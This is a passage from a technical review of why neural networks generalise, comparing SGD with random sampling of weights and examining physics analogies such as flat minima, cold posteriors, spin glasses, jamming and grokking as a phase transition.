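Temperatures and weight spectra describe networks that SGD has already trained, so they cannot show how much of the generalisation is due to SGD. To test this, several groups have drawn weights at random, kept only the settings that fit the training data, and compared the resulting networks with trained ones. As in Gardner's calculation for the perceptron, the networks they keep are samples from a Boltzmann distribution at zero temperature. If these networks generalise as well as trained ones, the Boltzmann distribution accounts for generalisation. This would not show that thermal noise is needed, because any method that sampled the solutions without bias would do as well.

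### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued for an older version of this idea, that networks generalise better at flat minima, where the loss changes little if the weights move. The weights there need fewer digits to describe, which suggests a simpler function. *Entropy-SGD* (Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a training method. An inner loop of Langevin dynamics explores the neighbourhood of the current weights, and the outer loop uses the result to raise the local entropy, roughly the logarithm of the volume of low-loss settings nearby. The method compared favourably with ordinary training on image and text networks. *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* (2020) found that local entropy predicts generalisation well in shallow and deep networks.

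Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that rescaling the weights can make a flat minimum sharp without changing the function. The earlier model, which multiplies its input by two weights, u and w, shows this when the loss is (uw − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function and both have zero loss, but the largest curvature is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. A theory that predicts better generalisation at (1, 1) because it is flatter must therefore be wrong.

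Local entropy does not resolve the ambiguity in this example, although Huang and Deng suggest that it does. The strip of low-loss settings is about seven times narrower around (10, 0.1) than around (1, 1), so a small ball of fixed size contains about a seventh as much low-loss volume there, and the local entropy is lower by about 2. The remedy is to fix a prior distribution over the weights, such as the bell curve from which the initial weights are drawn, and measure the total probability of each function instead of the volume around individual points. This total includes all the rescaled weight settings that compute the function.

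### The volume hypothesis and simplicity bias

Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues named the volume hypothesis in a 2023 paper. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) states it precisely: among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well have far more probability under the prior than those that do not. This is a claim about a network, a prior and a task together. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) points out that the hypothesis explains little on its own, because whether a solution generalises depends on the test data. Something about the network has to make the volumes favour the functions that occur in real tasks.

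The leading candidate is simplicity bias, the tendency of randomly chosen weights to compute simple functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured it in a network with seven on/off inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one on/off output. The network has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. They drew up to 10 billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies fitted a rule with no adjustable constants, in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(r ln 2^128). The rule gives the most common function a probability of about 1%, compared with 3 × 10^−39 if all functions were equally likely. The frequent functions were all simple, meaning that a program could compress the list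 of their 128 outputs. Nearly all functions are too rare to appear in a sample of this size, so for them the rule is an extrapolation.

Algorithmic information theory gives a reason to expect this pattern. For a broad class of maps from inputs to outputs, the probability that a random input produces the output x is at most

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) + b)

where K(x) approximates the length of the shortest program that prints x, and a and b depend only on the map. Here the map takes weights to functions. The bound does not prove that a network has a bias, since all functions could have tiny probabilities and still satisfy it. It says that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones must be simple.

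In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of a network's bias towards simple functions by changing the spread of its initial weights. This can move the network into a chaotic regime, in which small changes to the input produce large changes in the output. The move weakened the bias and harmed generalisation on structured data. They conclude that the strength of the bias matters because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Unless the probability of each function falls about as fast, most of the total probability goes to complex functions. The bias also explains why networks that have it fail on complex targets, since it helps only if the task is simple.

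Valle Pérez and colleagues also turned the bias into a guarantee. Let P(U) be the prior probability that a random network labels every training example correctly, which is Gardner's partition function divided by the total volume. If training samples the fitting networks in proportion to the prior, the average error ε on new examples almost certainly satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

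where m is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. They estimated P(U) for image classifiers trained on 10,000 examples with two categories. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, had an error of 2.3% on handwritten digits and a bound of 13.4%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 32% and 48.5%. The bounds are loose, but they rank the tasks correctly, and older bounds for such networks usually exceed 100%.

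A bound of 13.4% corresponds to a probability P(U) of roughly 10^−620 that randomly drawn weights fit the training set. Coin flips would get all 10,000 labels right with probability 10^−3,010, so the bias is enormous, but it is still far too weak for anyone to find a fitting network by drawing weights at random. The guarantee therefore rests on the assumption, which Valle Pérez and colleagues call informal, that SGD samples the zero-error region close to uniformly. Joar Skalse relies on the same assumption in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, which explains generalisation entirely by simplicity bias and near-uniform sampling.

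### Whether SGD finds functions in the same proportions

The most detailed test of the assumption is *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, including Skalse. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and nearly two million weights, to tell odd digits from even ones. They used 10,000 training images and stopped as soon as the network classified all of them correctly. They repeated this a million times from different starting weights. They identified each trained network by its answers on 100 test images, which allows 2^100 different functions, about 10^30, and counted how often each function appeared.

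The comparison used a million functions drawn from the Bayesian posterior, using the formula that holds when the layers are infinitely wide. The frequencies of functions under SGD and under the posterior agreed closely, usually within a factor of ten, for functions whose probabilities were many orders of magnitude above the average. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of SGD's results and 99.96% of the posterior's. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. The agreement also held for Adam and other variants of SGD, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and for a network that classified film reviews. SGD agreed less well with the neural tangent kernel, a theory of gradient descent in very wide networks, which reproduced only 65.8% of SGD's functions, weighted by probability.

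The agreement between SGD and the posterior is impressive, but it contains less information than the 10^30 possible functions suggest. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates of single images predicts the frequency of each function. The agreement therefore mostly reflects that SGD and the posterior had about the same error rate on each image, which might happen for many reasons with two good classifiers that share an architecture.

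The formula is also limited because it treats networks as infinitely wide, and infinitely wide networks cannot learn features. A network with 1,024 units per layer is close enough to infinite width for the formula to work, but Peleg and Hein (2024) object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the approximation does not apply to practical networks.

### Guess and check

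Chiang and colleagues avoided the approximation by sampling real networks. Their procedure, Guess and Check, draws all the weights at random, tests the network on the training set, and repeats until a network fits. The number of draws needed roughly doubles with each extra example in a two-category task, so the method works only for a few dozen examples. Using small versions of LeNet, an early convolutional network, they found that randomly sampled networks and SGD-trained ones had similar accuracy when they had similar loss. They concluded that SGD's bias is secondary.

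Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and traced much of the similarity to the initial weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, a far wider range than usual, which makes the network's output scores large. Once such a network classifies every example correctly, its loss is almost zero. If the correct category's score leads by 10, the loss is 0.000045, and the gradient shrinks by the same factor. SGD then practically stops, leaving the training examples close to the boundary between the categories.

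Peleg and Hein used SGD and Guess and Check, which samples weights at random, to produce 2,000 LeNets each that correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initial weights, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and Guess and Check 82.8%. With the standard, smaller initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of Guess and Check did not change, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not alter its classifications. When SGD started from networks that Guess and Check had found, it improved nearly all of them, although they already fitted the data. In this experiment, SGD therefore finds the solutions that generalise best even though they occupy a small part of the volume of weights that fit the data.

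By the same numbers, the architecture also accounts for much of the accuracy. A network with random answers would score about 50%, while a randomly sampled LeNet that fits 16 images has an expected score of 83%. Volume in weight space accounts for that gain of 33 points, and SGD adds another 13. SGD's contribution looks larger when measured by errors, since it cuts the error rate from 17% to under 4%.

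### Measuring volume at each level of accuracy

Guess and Check discards nearly all the networks it draws. Physicists have the same problem when they count rare arrangements of matter, and in 2001 Fugao Wang and David Landau published a method for solving it. Applied to a neural network, the method changes the weights at random and records the training and test accuracy after each change. It then lowers the probability of returning to combinations of accuracies that it has visited often. Once it visits all combinations equally, the amount by which it has lowered the probability of each one gives the volume of weight space that combination occupies. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied the method to a small network that separates points on intertwined spirals. Among networks that fitted the training points, those with very high test accuracy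 occupied the largest volume.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to networks of between 116 and about a million parameters and to four kinds of task, including image recognition and language modelling. They treated the weights as the positions of atoms and the loss as their potential energy, and used simulation methods from molecular physics to measure the entropy at each combination of training loss and test performance. A network drawn at random from those with a given training loss would almost certainly have the test accuracy with the most entropy, and this accuracy was generally higher than the one SGD reached. For small networks classifying handwritten digits, the typical random draw scored 0.76 and the SGD-trained network 0.68. The advantage was greater in narrow networks, and in one task it faded when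 the layers were 1,000 units wide.

This is the strongest experimental support for a thermodynamic explanation, and it contradicts Peleg and Hein directly. Pakman and colleagues noticed that the two groups had used very different amounts of data. They therefore used the Wang–Landau method on training sets between the two extremes, with 30, 300 or 600 images in ten categories. Their networks had 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1, which makes the volume a plain count. The largest run took 645 hours. The results for the smallest network on handwritten digits were typical:

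| Training images | Accuracy of a random fitting network | Accuracy after SGD | Accuracy after full-batch descent | Random network's error rate divided by full-batch descent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% | 2.2 |

SGD's lead over random sampling shrank from 27 points to 7. Pakman and colleagues infer that gradient training matters most when data are scarce, and that the volume hypothesis becomes more accurate with more data. The nearly equal errors that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 images are consistent with this.

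The table supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. Random sampling was less accurate than gradient training in all 18 combinations of network, data set and training-set size. In three of the six pairs of network and data set, SGD's lead grew slightly between 300 and 600 images. Accuracy gaps tend to shrink whenever both methods approach 100%, but in terms of error rates, full-batch descent's advantage over random sampling increased with more data, as the last column shows.

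Full-batch descent, which has no batch noise, also beat SGD in 16 of the 18 combinations, although the results varied a lot between runs. So the advantage of gradient training over random sampling in these experiments cannot come from thermal noise.

More data can also change which solutions occupy a large volume. Training on a small data set never yields the better networks that training on a large one does, even though those networks fit the small data set too. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) attributes this to the little volume they occupy among the solutions to the small problem. They are sharp minima there, yet they generalise better than the flat ones. Volume can thus explain poor generalisation as well as good generalisation.

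Two networks with the same test accuracy may still differ in other ways. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared high-entropy networks with networks trained by AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, on modular arithmetic. Both generalised, but after both had memorised some new, wrongly labelled examples, the high-entropy networks still scored about 95% on the original task, while the AdamW-trained ones scored about 75%. This difference should not exist if AdamW sampled typical solutions. The result supports aiming for high-entropy solutions in training, but it is evidence against the claim that ordinary training already reaches them.

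### The effects of width and depth

The experiments disagree about how network size affects random sampling. Chiang and colleagues reported that wider networks do better. Peleg and Hein attribute this result to how Chiang and colleagues normalised the loss, which makes it not comparable between networks of different widths. In Peleg and Hein's own tests on LeNet, a plain fully connected network and a small ResNet, randomly sampled networks fitted the data equally often and generalised about equally well at all widths, while SGD improved with width. Adding layers made random networks worse, and SGD either did not improve or also got worse. Pakman and colleagues found that width helped random sampling and that depth had mixed effects.

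Alexander and colleagues answered this question for a simpler model, in which a product of weight matrices must reconstruct an unknown matrix from too few measurements. The task is solvable because the matrix has low rank, meaning that a few patterns determine all its entries. They prove that Guess and Check gets worse as the weight matrices get wider, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. Gradient descent from small initial weights is known to succeed on this problem.

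In a product of two random matrices, each entry is a sum of many random terms. As the width goes to infinity, the entries become independent and normally distributed, so knowing some of them reveals nothing about the rest. This is why a wide network with randomly sampled weights fits the measurements without learning the pattern.

Depth has the opposite effect. When many random matrices are multiplied, a few directions dominate the product, so its rank is effectively low. The prior then favours low-rank solutions, which are the right kind for this task. Alexander and colleagues prove that, with suitable normalisation, generalisation under Guess and Check becomes perfect as depth grows. The theorems cover a model simpler than real networks, but they refute the volume hypothesis as a general law. Whether most of the weight settings that fit the training data also generalise depends on the architecture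 and on how well its bias matches the task.

### Sampling the posterior at temperature 1

The tests so far cover zero temperature or a fixed training loss, whereas a Bayesian learner samples at temperature 1. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), a single sample at temperature 1 often has a lower test error than the point of lowest loss, because it is more likely to land in minima with large evidence, which combines a minimum's depth with its volume.

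Pavel Izmailov, Sharad Vikram and colleagues tested the prediction on realistic networks in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the weights a random push, simulates their frictionless motion across the energy surface, and then accepts or rejects the end point so that the samples follow the Boltzmann distribution. Every step needs the gradient over the whole data set, so sampling ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, took tens of millions of passes through CIFAR-10 on 512 specialised processors.

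The averaged predictions of the samples were right on about 90% of test images, against about 83% for a single network trained by SGD. Averaging alone improves accuracy, so a fairer comparison is with a group of networks trained separately by SGD, which reached about 88%. Sampling from the Boltzmann distribution is therefore enough for this network to generalise well. But the samples' predictions differed noticeably from those of the SGD-trained group and were less accurate on corrupted images, so SGD was not drawing from the same distribution.

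In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Florian Wenzel, Kevin Roth and colleagues sampled weights from exp(−E/T) at different temperatures, using a noisy, batch-based relative of Langevin dynamics. At T = 1 the averaged predictions were worse than those of an ordinary SGD-trained network, but at temperatures well below 1 they were better. They named this the cold posterior effect. This effect is hard to reconcile with any account in which entropy produces generalisation, because cooling reduces the influence of entropy. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling only finds the lowest energy, which training with weight decay already tries to do.

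Bayesian theory says that T = 1 is optimal on average if the prior and the model of the data are correct, so researchers have looked for a mistake in one or the other:

- Data augmentation trains a network on flipped and shifted copies of each image. The copies contain extra information, but the usual formula still counts only the original images, so it gives the data too little weight. Lowering T gives them more. Izmailov and colleagues found little sign of the effect without augmentation.
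- Curated labels are cleaner than the formula assumes. Laurence Aitchison (2021) notes that the makers of benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 keep only images on which labellers agree. If one labeller gives the correct label with probability p, three independent labellers all do so with probability p³. Cubing the probability is the same as setting the temperature for the data term to 1/3.
- The prior may be poor. Wenzel and colleagues drew a ResNet-20 from the usual bell-curve prior and found that it tended to favour the same category for every image, which is hardly a sensible belief about photographs.

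Lorenzo Noci, Kevin Roth and colleagues (2021) tested the three proposed causes separately and found that each could produce the effect. Augmentation was sufficient but not necessary. Artificial curation produced the effect, but a data set that had actually been curated did not show it. The researchers do not expect to find a single cause or a simple fix. Yijie Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that the effect occurs only if the posterior at T = 1 underfits, meaning that it fits even the training data less well than it could. This condition covers all three causes, because each makes the data count for too little.

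The cold posterior effect is thus mainly evidence about mis-specified models. It does not refute Bayesian learning, but it does mean that T = 1 has no special status. The best temperature depends on the data and the prior, and researchers find it by trying several values, as they do with a learning rate. To fix the temperature in advance, a physical theory would have to predict the best value, and none of these explanations does so for a new task.

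### Training without batch noise

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2022), Jonas Geiping, Micah Goldblum and colleagues tested whether generalisation depends on the randomness of SGD. They removed that randomness by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the gradient of the full data set. SGD reached about 95.7% test accuracy, while plain full-batch training with the same number of passes through the data reached only about 75%. Much of the gap came from the number of steps, since full-batch training takes one step per pass and SGD takes hundreds. Taking ten times as many steps raised full-batch accuracy to about 87%, limiting unusually large gradients raised it to about 94%, and adding a penalty on the gradients closed the remaining gap.

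The penalty limits what the result shows. It is the average squared length of small-batch gradients, which theorists had already derived as the extra term that SGD with finite steps effectively minimises. That average equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the batch noise. Geiping and colleagues therefore removed the random fluctuations but kept their average effect on the path, which moves the weights away from regions where the training examples' gradients differ widely. The experiment rules out the strong claim that a network has to fluctuate to generalise. SGD's noise may still help through this average effect, although the effect does not resemble a heat bath.

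Gradient descent has biases even without noise. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* describes work that attributes the preference for flat minima to the instability of gradient descent at sharp ones, an explanation that does not involve temperature.

### From small networks to large ones

Every direct comparison with random sampling uses a small problem. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images, and Pakman and colleagues used 600 images and restricted each weight to two values. Mingard and colleagues used larger networks, but they sampled the posterior through a formula for infinitely wide networks. Izmailov and colleagues sampled a ResNet-20, which has hundreds of times fewer weights than even the smaller language models in use today, and the computation was already close to the limit of what was feasible.

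Large language models differ from the networks in these experiments in more than size. The volume hypothesis concerns networks that fit all their training data, which large language models rarely do, so the temperature matters for them and counting perfect solutions does not settle the question. The architecture and the optimiser can also influence the result much more on small tasks with few labels than on a large data set. The trend Pakman and colleagues found suggests that the optimiser may matter less at scale, but it covers only a twentyfold range of data, and their largest set is a hundredth of the standard digit collection.

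Estimates of volume exist for larger models. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the probability that a random draw from the initial distribution of a Pythia language model with 31 million weights would make almost the same predictions as the trained model. This measures the volume of the region around a single solution that training has found. Testing the volume hypothesis also requires the total volume of all the other solutions with the same training loss, which nobody has a way to measure for a language model.

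## Tests for phase transitions and glassy behaviour

Small networks can help predict how large ones behave if behaviour changes with size in a regular way. Physicists use such regularities to identify phase transitions, such as the freezing of water. Researchers have described several abrupt changes in neural networks as phase transitions, and have compared slow training to the slow motion inside a glass.

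### What counts as a phase transition

A system with finitely many states has no phase transitions in the strict sense. Its partition function Z is a finite sum of exponentials that vary smoothly with temperature, so its free energy is also smooth. A kink or jump can appear only in the limit of infinite size.

The competition between one state and a group of 100 becomes a phase transition in this limit. With N parts, the lone state has energy 0 and the group has 100^N states of energy N. The free energy per part is

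F/N = −(T/N) log(1 + exp(N(ln 100 − 1/T)))

As N grows, this approaches the lower of 0 and 1 − 4.6T, two straight lines that meet in a corner at T = 0.22. There the energy per part, which serves as the order parameter, jumps from 0 to 1. Physicists call a transition with such a jump first-order. In a continuous transition the order parameter changes without a jump, but its fluctuations grow without limit, and several quantities follow power laws whose exponents are called critical exponents. A change that stays gradual at every size is a crossover, not a phase transition.

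Experimenters cannot build infinite systems, so they compare several sizes. In the example, the group's probability depends on N and T only through the combination N(ln 100 − 1/T). The curves for all sizes therefore coincide when plotted against this combination, an effect physicists call data collapse. For a continuous transition, the horizontal axis is usually the distance from the critical point multiplied by L^(1/ν), where L is the size and ν is a critical exponent.

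Another test uses the Binder cumulant of the order parameter m,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

which is 0 if m follows a bell curve centred on zero and 2/3 if m is always +1 or −1. *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction*, a 2026 work on physical models, gives the standard reading. At a continuous transition, curves of U for different sizes cross at one point. At a first-order transition, U has a deep minimum, because the system is sometimes in one phase and sometimes in the other. If there is no common crossing, the change may be a crossover.

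Data collapse alone is weak evidence of a phase transition. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) found that the loss curves of models of different sizes fall on one curve when the final loss and the total computation are both rescaled to 1. The paper traces this to the power laws that relate loss to model size and data, and no phase transition is involved.

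### Loss surfaces and spin glasses

In 2015 Anna Choromanska and colleagues argued that the loss surface of a deep network resembles the energy of a spin glass, a system whose random couplings conflict with one another. For example, the energy may be lower when spins 1 and 2 agree, when spins 1 and 3 agree, and when spins 2 and 3 differ. No arrangement meets all three conditions, and in a large system such conflicts produce a great many local minima.

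The argument treats the output of a ReLU network as a sum over paths from input to output. Each path contributes its input value times the weights along it, provided every unit on the path is on. Choromanska and colleagues replaced the inputs and the on/off states with independent random numbers, and fixed the average squared weight at 1. In Pei's account, the loss is then, up to a constant factor,

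L = Σ X(i₁, …, i_H) w(i₁) ⋯ w(i_H)

where H is the number of layers of weights and the X are random numbers. This is the energy of a spherical spin glass, whose spins are continuous numbers. In very large systems of this kind, poor local minima are exponentially rare and most points where the slope is zero are saddles. If networks were the same, gradient descent would seldom get stuck at a high loss.

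The independence assumption is badly wrong for real networks. A network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 100,000 paths. For any one example, 10 input values and 200 on/off states determine all 100,000 random numbers in the formula, so those numbers cannot be independent. Choromanska, Yann LeCun and Gérard Ben Arous listed the unrealistic assumptions in a separate paper that year and posed removing them as an open problem. Huang and Deng report that nobody has verified the assumptions for practical architectures.

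### Ageing

Researchers can also test the comparison with glass by measuring how the weights move. When a liquid cools too quickly to crystallise, its molecules stay disordered and rearrange ever more slowly. Physicists detect this ageing by recording the state at a time t_w after cooling and measuring how far the system has moved after a further time t. In equilibrium this distance depends only on t, but in an ageing glass it also depends on t_w, because older samples move more slowly.

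*Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi et al., 2018) measured this distance for the weights of four image classifiers during SGD and compared it with the same distance in a standard spin-glass model whose energy contains products of three spins. The loss barely changed at first, then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time. During this second stage, the weights aged as in the spin glass. Once the loss was close to zero, the ageing stopped and the weights drifted along the bottom of the loss landscape.

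Unlike the networks, the spin glass ends with its energy at the level of the highest and widest minima, and reaching the lowest ones would take a time exponential in the number of spins. Since the networks did reach the lowest possible loss, Baity-Jesi and colleagues conclude that large barriers did not cause the networks' slowdown, and attribute it to a growing number of flat directions. Networks too small to fit their data did show typical glassy behaviour, so the comparison with spin glasses holds best for the networks least like modern overparameterised ones.

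In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024) measured how weights move under Langevin dynamics with uniform noise, because SGD noise is a poor model of thermal noise. Their networks had between 4,830 and 34,522 weights and classified handwritten digits as odd or even. At low temperatures the weights aged, and some moved much more than others, as molecules do in a glass. The share of weights that had barely moved fell as a power of time with an exponent of about −0.5, in line with a standard theory of glasses.

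Kerr Winter and Janssen did not find two central features of glass. Molecules in a glass rattle for a long time in a cage formed by their neighbours before they escape, but they saw no such caging of the weights. The time the weights took to move also did not diverge at any temperature above zero. The evidence supports slow, history-dependent motion at low temperature, which many disordered systems share, more than it supports a glass transition.

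### Jamming and the interpolation threshold

A closer comparison for networks that can only just fit their data is a box of soft grains, which repel each other only if they overlap. The energy of each contact is proportional to the square of the overlap. At low density the grains can be arranged without overlaps, so their energy is zero. At a critical density this becomes impossible, and the grains jam into a rigid solid.

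A common loss function for two categories has the same form. If the correct label y is +1 or −1 and the network's output is f, each example contributes

½ max(0, Δ)², with Δ = 1 − yf

An example with positive Δ is like a pair of overlapping grains. Removing weights from a network makes the examples harder to fit, just as packing grains more densely makes overlaps harder to avoid. The interpolation threshold is the point at which the training loss first reaches zero.

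Stefano Spigler, Mario Geiger and colleagues published a test of the analogy in 2019. Near the threshold, the number of examples with a small positive Δ varied as Δ^θ, with θ about 0.3, and the number with a small negative Δ varied as |Δ|^(−γ), with γ about 0.2. The theory of packed spheres predicts 0.42 for θ and 0.41 for γ. The group instead compared the network to packed ellipses, whose contacts obey different rules.

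They also found that the error on new examples peaked sharply at the threshold and then fell slowly as networks grew, a pattern now known as double descent. The peak disappeared when they stopped training early.

In linear regression the peak is a true singularity. In a large problem with φ weights per example and φ below 1, random errors in the labels add test error proportional to φ/(1 − φ). This factor is 1 at φ = 0.5, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99, and it diverges as φ approaches 1.

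Deep networks lack an exact formula of this kind. Kerr Winter and Janssen put the threshold for their networks at about 0.18 weights per example, or 5.6 examples per weight. A perceptron can fit at most two random labels per weight, so real labels are much easier to fit than random ones. But whether a network reached zero loss depended strongly on its initial weights, even above the threshold, and any amount of weight decay removed the transition. The jamming picture is thus well supported for small networks trained to completion without weight decay, but it is less useful for large language models, which rarely fit all their data.

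### Grokking as a first-order transition

Alethea Power and colleagues reported grokking in 2022. They trained small transformers on tables of modular arithmetic with some entries held back. The networks soon fitted the training entries perfectly while scoring little better than chance on the others. Much later, accuracy on the held-back entries rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, analysed grokking in networks trained by Langevin dynamics to equilibrium, where the weights follow a Boltzmann distribution by construction. In one model, the teacher is a linear function of the inputs plus a cubic correction. The order parameter Φ is the overlap between a hidden unit's weights and the teacher's direction. For inputs of dimension d, its probability is roughly exp(−d S(Φ)), where S does not grow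 with d.

With little data or a lot of noise, S has its lowest point at zero overlap, and no unit is aligned with the teacher. As the data increase or the noise falls, other minima appear near Φ = ±1 and deepen until they are as low as the first. Some units then move to the new minima. Rubin and colleagues compare these units to droplets forming in a vapour as it is compressed. Each droplet lowers the pressure, making the next one less favourable. In the network, each unit that aligns with the teacher reduces the remaining error, which keeps the minima equally low over a range of settings.

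For a network with 700 hidden units, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples, the theory predicts a transition at a noise strength of 0.18. Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, scaling the width, inputs and data together. The networks began to learn the cubic term near 0.18, and the change became sharper at larger sizes, as a phase transition requires. A network with fixed features would need about 500,000 examples to learn that term.

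The theory matches grokking less closely. It describes networks that have finished training, so it explains a sudden change as data or noise varies, but not the long delay during training. Rubin and colleagues also replace the sum over training examples with an average over all inputs, which removes the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking. For modular addition, they solve the model with the full addition table as training data and a sixth-power penalty on the weights.

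### Grokking as the relaxation of a glass

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for the barrier that a first-order transition implies. They trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 67 and mapped their entropy with the Wang–Landau method, as Yang and colleagues had done for other tasks. At low training loss, entropy rose without a dip from the memorising networks to the generalising ones. The typical test accuracy also changed continuously with training loss. They conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition.

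In their account, fast training resembles rapid cooling, which traps the network in a memorising state far from equilibrium. The network then relaxes slowly towards the much more numerous generalising states. Two further experiments support this. When they held the length of the weight vector at 30, grokking largely disappeared, and training stayed close to the equilibrium curve. A network trained with an optimiser they built from the Wang–Landau method generalised without the delay, and its weight vector grew to a length of about 175. This growth counts against explanations of grokking that require the weights to shrink.

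The two groups' results conflict less than Zhang and colleagues suggest. In Rubin and colleagues' theory, the barrier lies in the weights of each hidden unit, and units can cross it one at a time, so the error of the whole network falls gradually, with a kink but no jump. A map of entropy against test accuracy could therefore be smooth even if every unit crossed a barrier. Zhang and colleagues also sampled the barrier at only one modulus, so their experiment cannot show how the landscape changes with size.

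### Grokking at different sizes

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied the physicists' tests directly. They kept one transformer design and varied the modulus p, which sets the size of the addition table. Their control parameter was the fraction of the table used for training, and they trained 50 networks for every combination of p and training fraction. Their order parameter was the logarithm of the ratio between the variance of the network's internal activity along its five strongest directions and the variance along all the others. They ran a broad sweep first, then a finer one near the transition.

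| | Broad sweep | Fine sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Values of p | 13 primes, 53 to 251 | 6 primes, 149 to 397 |
| Training fraction where Binder curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Evidence against a crossover (AIC difference) | 11.4 | 16.8 |

The last row concerns the fluctuations between runs, whose peak should grow as a power of p at a transition but level off at a crossover. AIC is a standard score for comparing fitted curves. If each prime supplies one peak, the AIC difference of 11.4 means that the levelling-off curve had about 2.4 times the squared error of the power law, and 16.8 means about 16 times. This is good evidence against one kind of crossover, though the fine sweep has only six points.

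Bi and colleagues leave the type of transition open and could not extract reliable critical exponents. The lowest value of the Binder cumulant, extrapolated to infinite p, was near zero in the broad sweep and −0.67 in the fine one. Two coexisting phases could produce a value of −0.67, for example if a fifth of the runs had an order parameter of 1 and the rest 0, but the runs formed a single cluster.

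Bi and colleagues' limit of infinite size also differs from that of ordinary matter, where adding molecules does not exhaust any capacity. They kept the transformer's width at 128 while the table grew, so, as they acknowledge, the network would at some point be too small for the task.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, calculate five critical exponents. They trained 30 two-layer networks on addition modulo 97, treating training time as an inverse temperature and the total squared weight as the order parameter. They then placed the hidden units in a line, with strongly interacting units close together, and merged neighbours in pairs, as the renormalisation group does with the spins of a magnet. The exponents they calculated from the resulting change in the interactions were within 10% of those they measured directly. With the exponent ν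 = 1.44, the curves for seven moduli collapsed onto one.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The direct fits for three of the exponents each cover only about a threefold range of distance from the transition, and many curves look like power laws over so short a range. The fluctuations in squared weight peaked at step 118, but the fits use step 145 as the transition point. The 30 runs differ in their initial weights and data, and Chen and colleagues say the runs do not form a Boltzmann distribution. Their results describe how grokking sharpens with p but do not establish that it is a critical point.

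Two other studies from 2026 contradict each other. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, analysed bursts of change in the gradients at eight model sizes and found that their effective dimension rises above 1 when the network begins to generalise. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) reports that a similar quantity falls from 1.12 to 0.92. Both papers present crossing 1 as evidence of criticality, but neither quantity is a reliable measure of a transition until someone explains why they move in opposite directions.

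*Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) gets a clearer result from a simpler model, a linear student and teacher with matrices of size 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. The Binder curves cross at a single critical step size, and as the matrices grow, the overlap between student and teacher approaches the theoretical curve for infinite size. Grokking in ordinary training has no such theoretical curve. By contrast, *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) rescales the loss curves of pruned networks trained on data sets of different sizes, but the curves still don't match well. The statistic that measures the remaining mismatch should be near 1, but it is 26.6 at one setting and above 100 at others.

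### Jumps in the ability of language models

Some abilities of language models appear suddenly as the models grow. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases where small models scored near chance on a task and larger ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent, and others have compared them to phase transitions.

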